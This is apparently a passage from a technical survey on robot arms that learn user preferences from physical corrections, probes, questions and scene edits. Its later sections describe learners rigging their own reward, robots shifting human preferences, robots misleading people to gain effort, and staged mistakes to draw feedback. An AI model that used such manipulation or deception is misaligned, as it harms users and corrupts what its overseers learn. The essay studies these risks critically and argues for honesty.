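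The robot chooses the pair of paths with the largest expected information gain. The gain is large when each network predicts with high confidence which path the person would prefer, but the networks' predictions differ. If two networks give the first path a 95% chance of being preferred and the third gives it 5%, the expected gain is 0.65 bits. If all three give even odds, the answer is harder to predict but the expected gain is zero, because every network predicts that the person has no clear preference. The rule therefore favours questions that people should find easy to answer.

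A choice can give the robot more information than a push. When the robot thought it equally likely that its user did or didn't mind coffee being carried over the table, crossing the table gave it 0.53 bits. If it showed the user both routes and 95% of people picked the one that matched their objective, the choice would give it 0.71 bits. However, a choice between two paths gives at most 1 bit. A push can give more because it also has a direction and a size, and the correction beside the laptop in the Kalman filter example gave 1.16 bits.

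Mehta and Losey tested different mixtures of feedback with 15 simulated people, who gave six inputs each. Corrections alone led to better final paths than demonstrations alone or preferences alone, and all three together worked best. This doesn't show which kind takes the person the least effort, because guiding an arm through a whole task and picking a favourite each counted as one input. In another test, with 500 simulated people, the robot received one demonstration and then ten preferences. It learned significantly better when it chose which pairs to show than when it showed random pairs.

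Fifteen real people then taught a seven-joint arm one of three tasks. The unified method produced better final paths than two of the three alternatives on every task, and better paths than the third on one task. But participants didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback, and they didn't show a stronger preference for giving several kinds of feedback. With two of the other methods, people could have corrected part of the robot's motion but chose to demonstrate the whole task again, because after two demonstrations the robot was still far from what they wanted. Corrections, whether or not the robot prompts them, seem to suit cases where its motion is already close to what the person wants.

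Showing the person two paths takes as long as two runs, and they have to watch both. If the arm carries real coffee, it may also have to take a path the person dislikes, as it does when it probes, though here the person at least knows why. This method doesn't work halfway through a task, when there is no time to go back and show an alternative.

### Asking in words

Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of question. A robot arm could ask whether a path was acceptable (a label query), ask the user to show it what to do (a demonstration query), or ask whether distance from the laptop matters (a feature query). Their university, Georgia Tech, reports that 72% of participants called feature queries the smartest.

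Feature queries work well when several explanations fit the same push. If the laptop sits at the edge of the table, for example, the robot can ask "Is it the laptop or the table?" and learn which one matters in a few seconds. The person can also name something the robot has no feature for, such as a cat, although the robot then needs a way to detect cats.

Spoken answers are less precise about amounts than physical corrections. Most people could say they don't want coffee near the laptop, but few could say how long a detour they would accept to avoid it. Someone may not know their preference until they see the cup go past. A spoken question also interrupts whatever the user is saying or reading, and it won't work in a loud workshop or without a shared language. Speech recognition errors used to be another obstacle, though they should matter much less now. To avoid them in the 2010 study,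 an experimenter listened for four permitted sentences and pressed a button for each.

### Rehearsals and edited scenes

Losey and O'Malley's robot could choose its most informative situations in a virtual training scene, where nothing gets spilled. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) similarly uses extended reality so that a person can place a virtual arm over a virtual laptop, or swap an empty cup for a full one, without risking damage.

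The method also lets the person change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same path while the person moves objects until the path is acceptable. If they move only the laptop, the laptop must have been the problem, whereas a push on the robot might have been about the table. Moving objects can also express preferences unrelated to the arm's path, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

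Ngui and colleagues tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When trained only on corrections to the arm, all of their models learned to avoid the whole area. When the training data included moving the laptop away from the cup, a model that described each object by its position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right preference. Two more flexible models still avoided too wide an area, and an older method did not connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene.

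Editing the scene doesn't show the robot how fast the arm should move or how it should hold the cup. It also works only with objects the user can move, so not with a stove or a wall. A virtual rehearsal avoids that restriction, but the user has to set aside time for it and may care less about a virtual laptop than about their own. Rehearsal is better suited to an arm that will do the same job for months than to one lent for an afternoon.

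### An arm that is easier to correct

The robot could instead keep to its best path and make corrections easier. Mehta and Losey describe controllers that reduce the arm's resistance when a person pushes hard, so the person can move it freely. Other controllers make the arm pause or follow the person's hand.

How much this would help the robot learn depends on the observation model. In the path-level model of Losey and colleagues, halving the effort penalty λ doubles the size of the typical correction, while the scatter around it, which is proportional to 1/√λ, grows by a factor of only 1.4. Corrections therefore become clearer evidence of θ.

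Korkmaz and Bıyık's model gives the opposite result in at least one case. In the earlier example of a pass over the table, reducing the effort cost from 1 to 0.25 raises the share who push from 84% to 96% among users who mind, and from 16% to 40% among those who don't. The information gain falls from 0.37 to 0.30 bits because many more people push when they have nothing to correct. This is partly a quirk of the model, which implies that half of these people would push even if they had no reason to, provided it took no effort. Still, a very light arm would probably register more accidental bumps. It would also have less of the resistance that lets people feel where the arm is heading.

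The arm can also signal when it is uncertain, so that the user knows when a correction would be welcome. In *ASkDAgger* (2025), a robot that needs help presents its planned action and its uncertainty, and the teacher responds to the plan. Earlier methods also asked for help when the robot was uncertain, but didn't use its planned action. An arm could announce that it is about to pass to the left of the laptop and is uncertain about that path. The user could then object before the cup gets there, or say nothing.

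A robot can signal doubt without speaking. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had the robot Simon ask questions through gestures. They hoped the gestures would show teachers where Simon was uncertain, but the preliminary results were more complicated than they expected. An arm probably shouldn't signal doubt by moving hesitantly, because hesitation can lead people to push it even when its path is fine. Any doubt signal depends on someone paying attention, and people will learn to ignore it if the arm gives it on every run.

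### Acting cautiously until told

A robot arm can avoid everything its user might mind, much as Losey and O'Malley's robot does when nobody is there to correct it. This requires no effort from the user, but the arm may never learn that its detours are unnecessary, like the robot that always took the long way around the laptop.

This is a reasonable policy for a short job, or when a mistake would be serious. The robot can't follow it when every path comes close to something the user might want it to avoid, for example if there is no room to go around both the laptop and the letters. It then has to choose which one to pass close to, or ask the user.

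### When motion has the advantage

The example with two routes round a laptop also allows a comparison between probing and asking. Taking the short way as a probe had an expected loss of 1.73 on that run. Suppose the robot instead asks before setting off, and the answer is as reliable as a push, which is right nine times in ten. The expected loss on the run is then 0.17 plus the loss to the user from being asked. Asking is better unless that added loss is more than 1.56, or about as much as three pushes. If it equals the loss from one push, 3 further runs are enough to make up for it, compared with 11 for the probe.

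If the cup is empty, taking the short way when it is wrong costs only 0.5 on the probing run, and the expected loss of the probe falls to 0.68. Asking is then better only if a question costs less than about 0.62, barely more than one push. So a robot should generally ask about a risky departure from its path, but trying a small, harmless one may be less trouble than asking.

Interrupting some tasks to ask a question burdens the person much more than pushing the robot does. If a person and a robot arm are carrying a heavy panel together, stopping to discuss the route means both have to hold the weight for longer. The person's hands are already on the panel, so responding to a slight change of direction takes little extra effort. The robot may not even need to deviate, because it can already sense how the person is steering. A probe helps only where people with different objectives would otherwise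 steer the same way.

Motion also has an advantage for preferences that people find hard to describe. Few people could tell a robot how much a bent wrist bothers them compared with a raised elbow, but Bestick and colleagues' robot could learn about this from how people took hold of an object. People would probably also struggle to say at what distance a cup starts to feel too close to a laptop. A robot arm could ask once whether the laptop matters, then look for that distance by moving the cup a few centimetres nearer or farther on ordinary runs, with an empty cup where possible.

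## How should a robot interpret a correction that it provoked?

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup a little farther from the table than usual to find out what its user prefers, and the user pushes the cup back. Part of that push only undoes what the robot did on purpose, and the rest is evidence of what the user wants. Standard learning rules don't separate the two because they assume the arm was following the path the robot rated best.

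An example with one unknown weight, θ, shows how large the error can be. Let d be the cup's distance from the table, and suppose the person values a path at θd − d²/2, where d²/2 is the penalty for a longer detour. The best distance is then θ. The robot estimates that θ is 0.5, but the person's true θ is 0.3.

The usual update rule takes the difference between the corrected path and the path the arm was on, multiplies it by a learning rate, here 0.5, and adds the result to the estimate. If the arm follows its best path, at 0.5, and the person moves it to 0.3, the difference is −0.2 and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the robot exaggerates to 0.8 and the person pushes the arm back to 0.3, the difference is −0.5. The same preference now moves the estimate 2.5 times as far, to 0.25, which is past the correct value. If the robot probes at 0.2 and the person pushes the arm up to 0.3, the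 difference is +0.1 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.55, although the person wants the cup closer to the table than the robot had thought.

### Which path to compare with

Losey and O'Malley's Kalman rule would avoid this problem if not for one substitution. The rule first compares the corrected path with the best path under the current estimate. Losey and O'Malley then replace that best path with the path the robot followed, since their robot follows the best path anyway. The substitution changes nothing for a passive robot, but a probing robot should leave it out. Without it, the difference is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 in all three cases.

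This works only if the person pushes the arm all the way to where they want it. Suppose they push it from 0.8 to 0.6 and stop because that is close enough, though they would prefer it lower. Comparing 0.6 with 0.5 gives +0.1, so the weight goes up even though the person pushed down. The usual rule compares 0.6 with 0.8 and gives −0.2, which at least has the right sign. People probably stop short quite often, since pushing takes effort.

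Neither comparison is right in general, because the place where a push ends depends both on what the person wants and on where the arm was. The path-level observation model of Losey and colleagues includes both. In this example, it predicts that a person who finds the arm at d_r will most probably move it to the distance d_h that maximises

θd_h − d_h²/2 − λ(d_h − d_r)²

which works out as

d_h = (θ + 2λd_r) / (1 + 2λ)

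If λ is zero, effort doesn't matter and the person always finishes the correction. If λ is 0.75, they cover 40% of the distance, so someone who wants 0.3 and starts from 0.8 stops at 0.6. The robot can run the calculation backwards:

θ = d_h + 2λ(d_h − d_r) = 0.6 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3

The same idea gives an update rule for any number of features. The gradient of the logarithm of the observation model leads to

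θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − E[Φ(ξ_h) | ξ_r, θ])

The robot compares the correction it received with the one it predicted from its current estimate and the path it followed. If the arm was on its best path, the robot predicted no correction, and the rule reduces to the usual one. The table shows all three comparisons for a person who wants 0.3.

| Person | Arm's path | Path after the push | Compared with the arm's path | Compared with the best path under the estimate | Compared with the expected correction |
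|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the correction | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Finishes the correction | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Finishes the correction | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Goes 40% of the way | 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Goes 40% of the way | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.08 |
| Goes 40% of the way | 0.2 | 0.24 | +0.04 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only the comparison with the expected correction gives the same result for the same person wherever the arm was.

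To infer θ from a correction, the robot has to know λ. If it wrongly assumes that this person finishes their corrections, it will conclude from the push from 0.8 to 0.6 that they want 0.6. Probing can help, because only a θ of 0.3 and a λ of 0.75 fit both that push and the push from 0.2 to 0.24. If the arm had stayed at 0.5, the robot couldn't have distinguished a person who wants 0.42 from one who wants 0.3 but stops short. Real pushes are noisy, so the robot would need many more than two.

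A second push can also show that the first was unfinished. If the person moves the arm from 0.8 to 0.6, watches it, and then pushes it down to 0.3, they did not want 0.6. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* uses a likelihood suited to this case. For each candidate objective, it compares the score of the person's whole series of pushes with the best score that any series of the same length could have reached from the robot's initial path. Finding that best score is slow, so the robot computes it beforehand for a sample of objectives and stores the results. The comparison does not require the initial path to be the robot's best guess, but a probing robot would need a stored set for each path it might try.

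In a web-based navigation task and an in-person task with a robot arm, the method did better than both treating pushes as independent and comparing only the first and final paths. The robots in those tests started on poor paths because they had the wrong objective, not because they were probing.

### Using only the direction of a push

If its model of effort may be unreliable, a robot could ignore how far the person pushed. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) assume only that a correction points in a direction that would improve the robot's current motion. Each correction then rules out every objective under which that direction would have made the motion worse. They prove that the estimate of the objective converges, and they allow for clumsy pushes by averaging several before each update.

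They ignore the size of a correction because people easily overshoot when the robot is nearly right. If someone wants 0.3, a push from 0.5 improves the path only if it ends between 0.1 and 0.5, while a push from 0.4 has to end between 0.2 and 0.4. In two games with human players and an experiment with a real quadrotor, their method succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than the methods they compared it with.

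The direction of a correction alone is still valid evidence when the robot is probing, provided the robot interprets it relative to the path it followed. A downward push from 0.8 means that θ is below 0.8, and an upward push from 0.2 means that it is above 0.2. Both inferences hold for this person, even if they don't finish the correction. An exaggerated path also leaves more room for overshooting, since a downward push from 0.8 can go past θ and still end closer to it than the robot started.

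However, exaggeration makes the direction of a push less informative. Suppose the robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and the person always pushes the right way. A push at 0.5 then halves the range, a gain of 1 bit. At 0.8 the expected gain is only 0.72 bits, because the robot could already guess that the person would probably push down. The robot Jin and colleagues describe always follows the best path for its current guess, so their convergence proof may not hold for a robot that strays from that path.

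### What the person thinks the arm is doing

A person who doesn't know that the arm is probing may think 0.8 is the robot's real intention. If they also expect the robot to learn only a little from each push, they may over-teach by pushing the arm down to 0.1. A robot that assumes finished corrections would infer a preference of 0.1. A robot using the model with λ = 0.75 does much worse. It assumes the person stopped short even at 0.1 and infers −0.95, which is below the table top.

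Another person may think the arm has malfunctioned and put it back at 0.5, where it usually goes. This corrects only the error that the robot provoked. The person might still prefer 0.3 but never have thought it worth mentioning. If so, a robot that assumes people always move the arm all the way to where they want it would treat the correction as confirming a wrong estimate.

The robot can allow for this by keeping a belief about how the person teaches as well as what they want. Suppose it considers θ equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 and, independently, the person equally likely to finish corrections or only restore the usual path. After a push from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that the person wants 0.5 rises to two thirds, whereas it would have risen to 1 if the robot had assumed that everyone finishes corrections. A probe at 0.3 could then show which value the person wants, because someone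 who wants 0.3 has no reason to move the arm from there.

Losey and O'Malley tested joint inference of this kind in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), though with demonstrations instead of provoked pushes. A robot that learned the person's teaching strategy along with their objective came closer to behaving as the person wanted. When the demonstrations contained noise that the robot had not modelled, it made more mistakes about the strategy but still behaved about as well as an ideal learner. Likewise, a probing robot may not need to identify a person's teaching strategy exactly, and may mainly need to avoid being certain of the wrong one.

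How clearly the arm moves also affects what a person believes about it. Wang and colleagues cite two works for including legibility in a model of human feedback, one of which is Wang and Fitzgerald's *Legibility-aware learning from corrections* (2024). The earlier example of two coasters, where the probability at the halfway point was 0.82 on the straight path and 0.97 on the bowed one, shows why this could matter. Suppose a user who wants the left-hand coaster steps in once they are 90% sure that the arm is heading right. If nobody has pushed by the halfway point, the robot has evidence on the bowed path that the user doesn't want the left-hand coaster, but it has learned very little on the straight path, because even a user who disagreed would still be waiting.

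This depends on people acting on what they infer from the motion. The sixty-person study found no sign that legible motion led people to correct the robot earlier, so a robot should give this kind of evidence little weight until someone has measured the effect.

### When the push came

The timing of a correction can help show what the person was objecting to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues calculate how likely a correction at that moment would have been for each possible goal, given the robot's planned path. They combine this with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. Timing improved the estimate of the goal when the data included only corrections made in the first 70, 80 or 90% of the path. When the data also included the latest corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using the grip and first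 movement alone. Timing also didn't help once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

These were offline tests on recorded corrections, so no robot changed its behaviour as a result. Still, the method suits a probing robot better than most methods, because it takes the robot's path as given and doesn't assume it was the best one. Some of the recorded paths were deliberately exaggerated or headed for the wrong place. The method starts by treating all goals as equally likely, so a robot that had already learned something would need to replace that assumption with its current belief.

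Wang and Fitzgerald tested two versions of how the robot's behaviour looks before a push, one in which it gets steadily worse and one in which it first gets better, reaches a peak and then gets worse. The steady decline predicted the time left before a push with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the version with a peak, and was also better for inferring the goal. They assumed a steady decline in their later analysis.

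The peak may be the more natural assumption for a probe. An arm that rises from the table to 0.8 passes through 0.3, so for this person the motion gets better before it gets worse. If the robot could locate the peak, it could infer the preferred distance without relying on where the push ended. This is a guess, because Wang and Fitzgerald tested neither probing nor online learning.

They also treat the corrected path as better than the planned path, but not necessarily ideal. In the example, a push from 0.8 to 0.6 then means that θ is below 0.7, and a push from 0.2 to 0.3 means that θ is above 0.25. Both are true, and the second gives the robot no reason to raise an estimate of 0.5. The comparison fails only if the person overshoots badly.

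Wang and colleagues advise that a robot that often fails should give less weight to its motion before a correction and more to the correction itself. A probing arm can follow this advice, but it still has to account for the path it was on to interpret the push. They also advise treating the lack of a correction as weaker evidence of approval when the robot usually performs well. That advice depends on the error rates whose labels seem to have been swapped. If they were, the advice should be reversed.

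### When no feature explains the push

All of this assumes that the robot can represent what the push was about. Keeping a full probability distribution over objectives doesn't remove this assumption, because the probabilities always add up to one. Even if every objective the robot can consider is wrong, Bayes' rule still shifts probability toward the one that best fits the push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that such a robot considers which hypothesis is correct but never whether any of them is.

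The robot can estimate how well its hypotheses explain what the person did, and learn less from input that they explain badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends this approach to demonstrations. One way to picture this is to multiply the exponent of the observation model by a confidence factor. When the factor is close to zero, every objective makes the push about equally likely, so the push hardly changes the robot's belief.

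A probing robot has to judge this fit against the path it followed, or it may mistake the effect of its own probe for a missing feature. It can also test its features in a way that a passive robot cannot. Suppose a lamp hangs 0.5 above the table along the arm's route, and the robot has no feature for lamps. When the arm passes at 0.8, the person pushes it up to 0.9. With λ = 0.75, this looks like a preference for 1.05, which is high but not absurd. When the arm passes at 0.2, the person pushes it down to 0.1, which implies a preference for −0.05. No single weight fits both pushes, so the robot has good reason to suspect that the person was not correcting its distance from the table.

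If the robot averaged the two estimates, it would get 0.5 and carry the coffee into the lamp. Ignoring both pushes would be no better in this case, because its estimate was already 0.5. Low confidence stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still has to find out what the person was avoiding.

The person's words may help the robot work out what a correction is about. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) combines physical corrections with language in a single Bayesian update, and uses the language to clarify which features matter. If the user says "mind the lamp" while pushing the robot, a robot that can detect lamps could add the lamp as a missing feature without changing its estimate for the table.

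## Can a robot that provokes corrections steer what it is told?

A robot can interpret every push correctly and still influence how people correct it, because it chooses the situations in which they push. So far we have assumed that the person wants something definite and that the risk is the robot misreading it. The problem is harder if the robot's choice of motion determines which correction the person gives, or changes what the person wants.

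Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a car that approaches roadworks and prompts the person at the wheel, who is watching a film, to check the road. They look up briefly and say they are ready. They may have taken in the scene, or they may only have done what the car asked. Feng lists separating revealed behaviour from induced behaviour as an open problem. Pushing a robot arm near a laptop is ambiguous in the same way, because the user may care about the laptop or may only be reacting to an arm that came surprisingly close.

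### What a correct model guarantees

If the person's objective is fixed and the observation model is correct, Bayes' rule prevents one kind of steering. Before a probe, the robot can work out the belief that each response o would lead to and average over the responses:

Σ_o P(o) P(θ | o) = Σ_o P(θ) P(o | θ) = P(θ)

The average of the robot's possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the belief it started with. In the example of two routes round a laptop, the robot gave the long way a probability of 0.70. A push, which had a probability of 0.66, would raise this to 0.955, and no push would lower it to 0.206. The weighted average is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70.

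The same holds for every other motion the robot could choose. Some motions will move its belief further than others, but it can't expect any of them to move its belief in a chosen direction. If it expected a probe to bring its belief to 0.80, its belief should already be 0.80.

This is an average over the robot's own uncertainty. Good evidence should move the robot's estimate toward the person's actual preference, and the probe does this. On average, the probability that the person prefers the long way rises to 0.88 if they do and falls to 0.28 if they prefer the short way.

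The guarantee also covers only beliefs, not which route the robot takes. Without the probe, the robot always takes the long way. After the probe, it takes the short way 34% of the time. If the short way saved battery and the planner accounted for that, the robot would have a reason to probe that had nothing to do with the person.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose some users like the short way but have only ever seen the arm take the long one. When it takes the short way, they think it has a fault and push it back 60% of the time, while the robot's model assumes 10%. Averaged over all users, the robot's belief that people want the long way is then 0.81 after one probe instead of 0.70, so probing itself raises that belief.

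Repeating the probe makes this worse. Under the robot's model, each push multiplies the odds that the user prefers the long way by nine, and each run without a push divides them by nine. If a user who likes the short way pushes on six probes out of ten, the odds rise 81-fold and the robot ends up 99.5% sure of the wrong answer. A passive robot would have stayed at 70%. A planner that stopped probing when one more response couldn't change its route would stop sooner, but probably on the wrong route.

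*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) examines this problem in experiments that use earlier results to select the next observation. The bias appears only when the model is wrong, and its size depends on how wrong the model is. In a test on learning user preferences, it severely degraded predictions. Assuming noisier observations reduces the bias. If the robot had assumed that 70% of users who dislike the short way push, and that 30% of those who like it do too, the same ten probes would have left it 93% sure of the wrong conclusion, which would be easier to reverse.

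### When the preference moves

Few people know exactly how far they want a cup to be from a table. They may start from the path the arm shows them and adjust it until it seems all right, which psychologists call anchoring. Wang and Fitzgerald also don't assume that a corrected path is the person's ideal.

Suppose the person who wants the cup 0.3 from the table shifts their preference 40% of the way towards any path they see. If the robot probes at 0.8, they come to want 0.5, push the arm there and are satisfied. A person who still wants 0.3 but gives up after 60% of the distance would also stop at 0.5, so the robot can't tell from the push alone whether it has tired someone or changed their mind. If it assumes tiredness, it infers 0.3, and a person whose preference has shifted will then push the arm out again on the next run.

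The 40% is invented. The experiments by Losey and colleagues and the sixty-person study can't supply a real figure, because participants in both were told what the arm was meant to do and so had little preference to shift. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that the effect is general: a social robot that adapts to a user's preference changes the user's behaviour, which in turn changes the preference. Some preferences are probably firmer than others. What the robot did last should affect how near people will let a cup come to a laptop more than it affects how a bent wrist feels to them.

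Planners that probe for a person's goal usually assume that the probing doesn't affect that goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot steer a person towards states in which people with different goals would act differently next. They assume that nobody switches goals partway through. In their cooking task, where a robot and a person prepare one of up to 30 meals, many recipes begin with the same steps. A cook who hadn't yet chosen between pancakes and muffins might simply make whichever the robot had made easier, and the robot would record that as the cook's goal from the start.

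Ghose and colleagues used the same framework for a robot that plays hide-and-seek against a person. They report that the framework inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives in both settings. So the technique works just as well when the robot uses the information against the person. In the driving study by Wang and colleagues, a simulated car uses what it learns about the driver behind it to influence that driver. Once it has estimated that the driver wants to go faster than a set speed, it brakes to block them until they change lanes. Wang and colleagues, too, assume that the driver's style stays constant.

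### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define precisely when a learner can steer its own lessons. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function

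Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π, that is, for every way the learner might choose its actions. Otherwise it is riggable, and the learner's actions can shift, in expectation, which objective it ends up with.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. The correct reward function must then depend only on the environment μ, so that the learner is just finding out which environment it is in:

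P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, asking either one only reveals their shared answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. If the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

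A riggable learner will sacrifice reward to get the answer that scores higher. Suppose banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, and asking the mother subtracts a point whichever career becomes the objective. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because doing so yields 9 points instead of 1, even though the child learns nothing from the question.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simple learning agent on a grid of twelve squares. In one version, both parents would say doctor if asked. The agent never asked them, because until it did, its objective remained an even mixture of the two careers and it could collect the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 by the correct objective, when 0.9 was possible. So rigging can also mean avoiding feedback. A robot arm with a similar flaw might avoid places where its user would object.

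A robot that learns a fixed θ by Bayes' rule, with a correct model, is uninfluenceable because θ is a fact about its environment. The usual update rule is riggable. In the cup example, the robot's estimate for the same person ended at 0.55 or 0.25, depending on where it probed. Even a perfect learner is riggable if its target is whatever the person wants after the run, because anchoring lets the robot move that target to 0.5 by showing 0.8, or to 0.26 by showing 0.2.

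### Which objective should count?

If the arm can change what a person wants, someone has to decide whether it should serve the person's earlier or later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual planning model so that θ can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the machine does. They say a policy influences the person if θ evolves differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing. An incentive to influence exists if every optimal policy influences the person.

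The cup example contains such an incentive. Under the earlier formula for the value of a path, θd − d²/2, the person's best path is worth θ²/2, which is 0.045 for someone who wants 0.3 and 0.125 for someone who wants 0.5. Suppose the robot already knows that the person wants 0.3, and that one run at 0.8 would permanently shift this to 0.5. That run is worth −0.08 by the original preference, 0.125 less than the best path, but each later run then scores 0.08 more. If there are two later runs, a robot that scores each run by the preference the person holds at the time gets a higher total by shifting the preference, even though it has nothing left to learn. The person is worse off on every run by their original preference.

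This trick works because the model compares the scores of two different objectives as if they were on one scale. Measuring loss from the person's own best path prevents the trick, since the best path under either objective has zero loss. But the robot would still have an incentive to change what the person prefers. In the two-route example, the long way has an expected loss of 0.30 because the person may prefer the short one. If many runs on the long way gradually made them prefer it, the loss would disappear without the robot learning anything.

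Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases, a machine scored on people's satisfaction at each moment will have an incentive to influence them if it plans far enough ahead and the influence makes them easier to please. That is a problem for a household robot arm, because a long future also makes probing worthwhile. Planning only one step ahead does not solve this, since some influence raises the score immediately.

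They compare eight answers to the question of whose preference should count and find fault with all of them. Serving the person's final preference lets the machine shape that preference freely. Serving the initial one would keep the cup at 0.3 even if the person had come to prefer 0.5 for reasons of their own. One of their own proposals allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as good as the machine doing nothing. This rule is safe, but in several of their examples doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies it.

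An arm that carries coffee every day has no obvious neutral motion. If its best estimate is 0.5 and it never probes, each run still shows the person 0.5. With the same 40% pull, one run would move someone's preference from 0.3 to 0.38, and further runs would bring it closer to 0.5. Passive learning can therefore shift preferences too, towards the robot's mistaken initial estimate.

### A robot that benefits from being misunderstood

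Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots that mislead people when doing so benefits the robot. The robot knows the person's objective, but the person has to infer the robot's objective from its behaviour. For example, the two might be laying a table, each preferring that the other carry the plates. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if its objective were common knowledge. If the robot brings only one plate, the person concludes that it has difficulty carrying plates and fetches two more. In one worked case, this gives the person a reward of 2. A person with the same expectations who allowed for a bluff would have received 4, because the robot would have carried all the plates.

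To test this on people, Losey and Sadigh had ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 use a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pendulum on a cart. Everyone did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. Half started with the unbalancing robot. The robot's reward included both keeping the pendulum upright and getting the person involved.

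Participants were more involved with the unbalancing robot, using the controls for a significantly larger share of the time than with the helpful robot, but the pendulum was upright for significantly less of the time. They also misread the unbalancing robot's goal. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but participants' agreement that the robot wanted this was 3.45 on a seven-point scale for the unbalancing robot and 5.60 for the helpful one. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well.

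The study doesn't show that the misunderstanding caused the extra effort, since a pendulum that keeps getting tipped over needs more attention whoever people think is tipping it. The survey tests also seem to treat two answers from each person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The robot already knew what people wanted, so it learned nothing useful from their extra involvement. A designer who rewards a robot arm for the number of corrections it receives could likewise keep users busier and make the task go worse without the arm learning anything.

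### Staged mistakes

A staged mistake takes advantage of the user's belief that the robot is doing its best. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether people training a software agent would give feedback more often if the agent deliberately chose worse actions whenever their feedback dropped off. Such mistakes can draw more feedback.

There is a reasonable case for letting a robot arm make a deliberate mistake to prompt a correction. The mistake can be small and easy to undo, such as passing a little too near the laptop with an empty cup, and the person benefits for months after a few seconds of annoyance. Losey and Sadigh suggest that misleading behaviour could help in rehabilitation, where patients who get too much help from a robot do too little themselves. In one of their simulations, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. When the robot first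 pushed the wrong way, the total cost for both of them fell because the person took over sooner.

However, the person hasn't agreed to be deceived into doing physical work with a hand near moving machinery. Trust may also suffer, since Aliasghari found that even small errors can damage it. Users could also correct the robot less if they find out that some mistakes are staged, because they would have less reason to correct the real ones. The robot would then treat the lack of correction as approval.

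An important test of a probe is whether it would still work if the robot announced it. Someone who minds coffee near their laptop will still mind when they know the arm is trying out a different route, but a feigned failure is much less effective once people know that the robot could have managed alone. This favours varying the route over staging a mistake. Users can also consent in advance to the arm sometimes trying other routes, without being told on which runs it will do so.

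### Remedies

Telling people that a run is a trial can reduce how much the robot learns from it. Suppose users see less point in correcting such a run, and the effort cost in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model rises from 1 to 2. In the earlier example of a pass over the table, the share who push then falls from 84% to 50% among users who mind and from 16% to 2% among the rest. The information gain drops from 0.37 to 0.25 bits, about two thirds of its original value. Honesty seems worth that loss, though the real effect of an announcement could be larger or smaller.

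Researchers have tried related kinds of openness. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) describes an in-person study of a robot that asked people to choose between pairs of paths, and picked the pairs partly to reveal what it had learned so far. Li, Hung and colleagues designed training interfaces that show people information about a software agent to draw more and better feedback, which needs no staged mistakes. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a humanoid robot. Faulty behavior reduced trust in the robot, but its ability to speak prevented almost all of the loss. Speech that restores trust in a faulty robot could also hide deliberate faults. None of this work tested a robot arm that announces its probes.

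Limiting the size of a probe limits the harm it can do, but is a weaker defence against anchoring. In the example of the arm that only clipped the corner of the table, the intrusion was a quarter as large but gave about a sixteenth of the information. If the shift in preference is proportional to the intrusion, the small probe shifts the person's preference about four times as much per unit of information. Dragan and Srinivasa tested a limit on exaggeration with real users, but they used it to keep the motion understandable, not to protect users' preferences.

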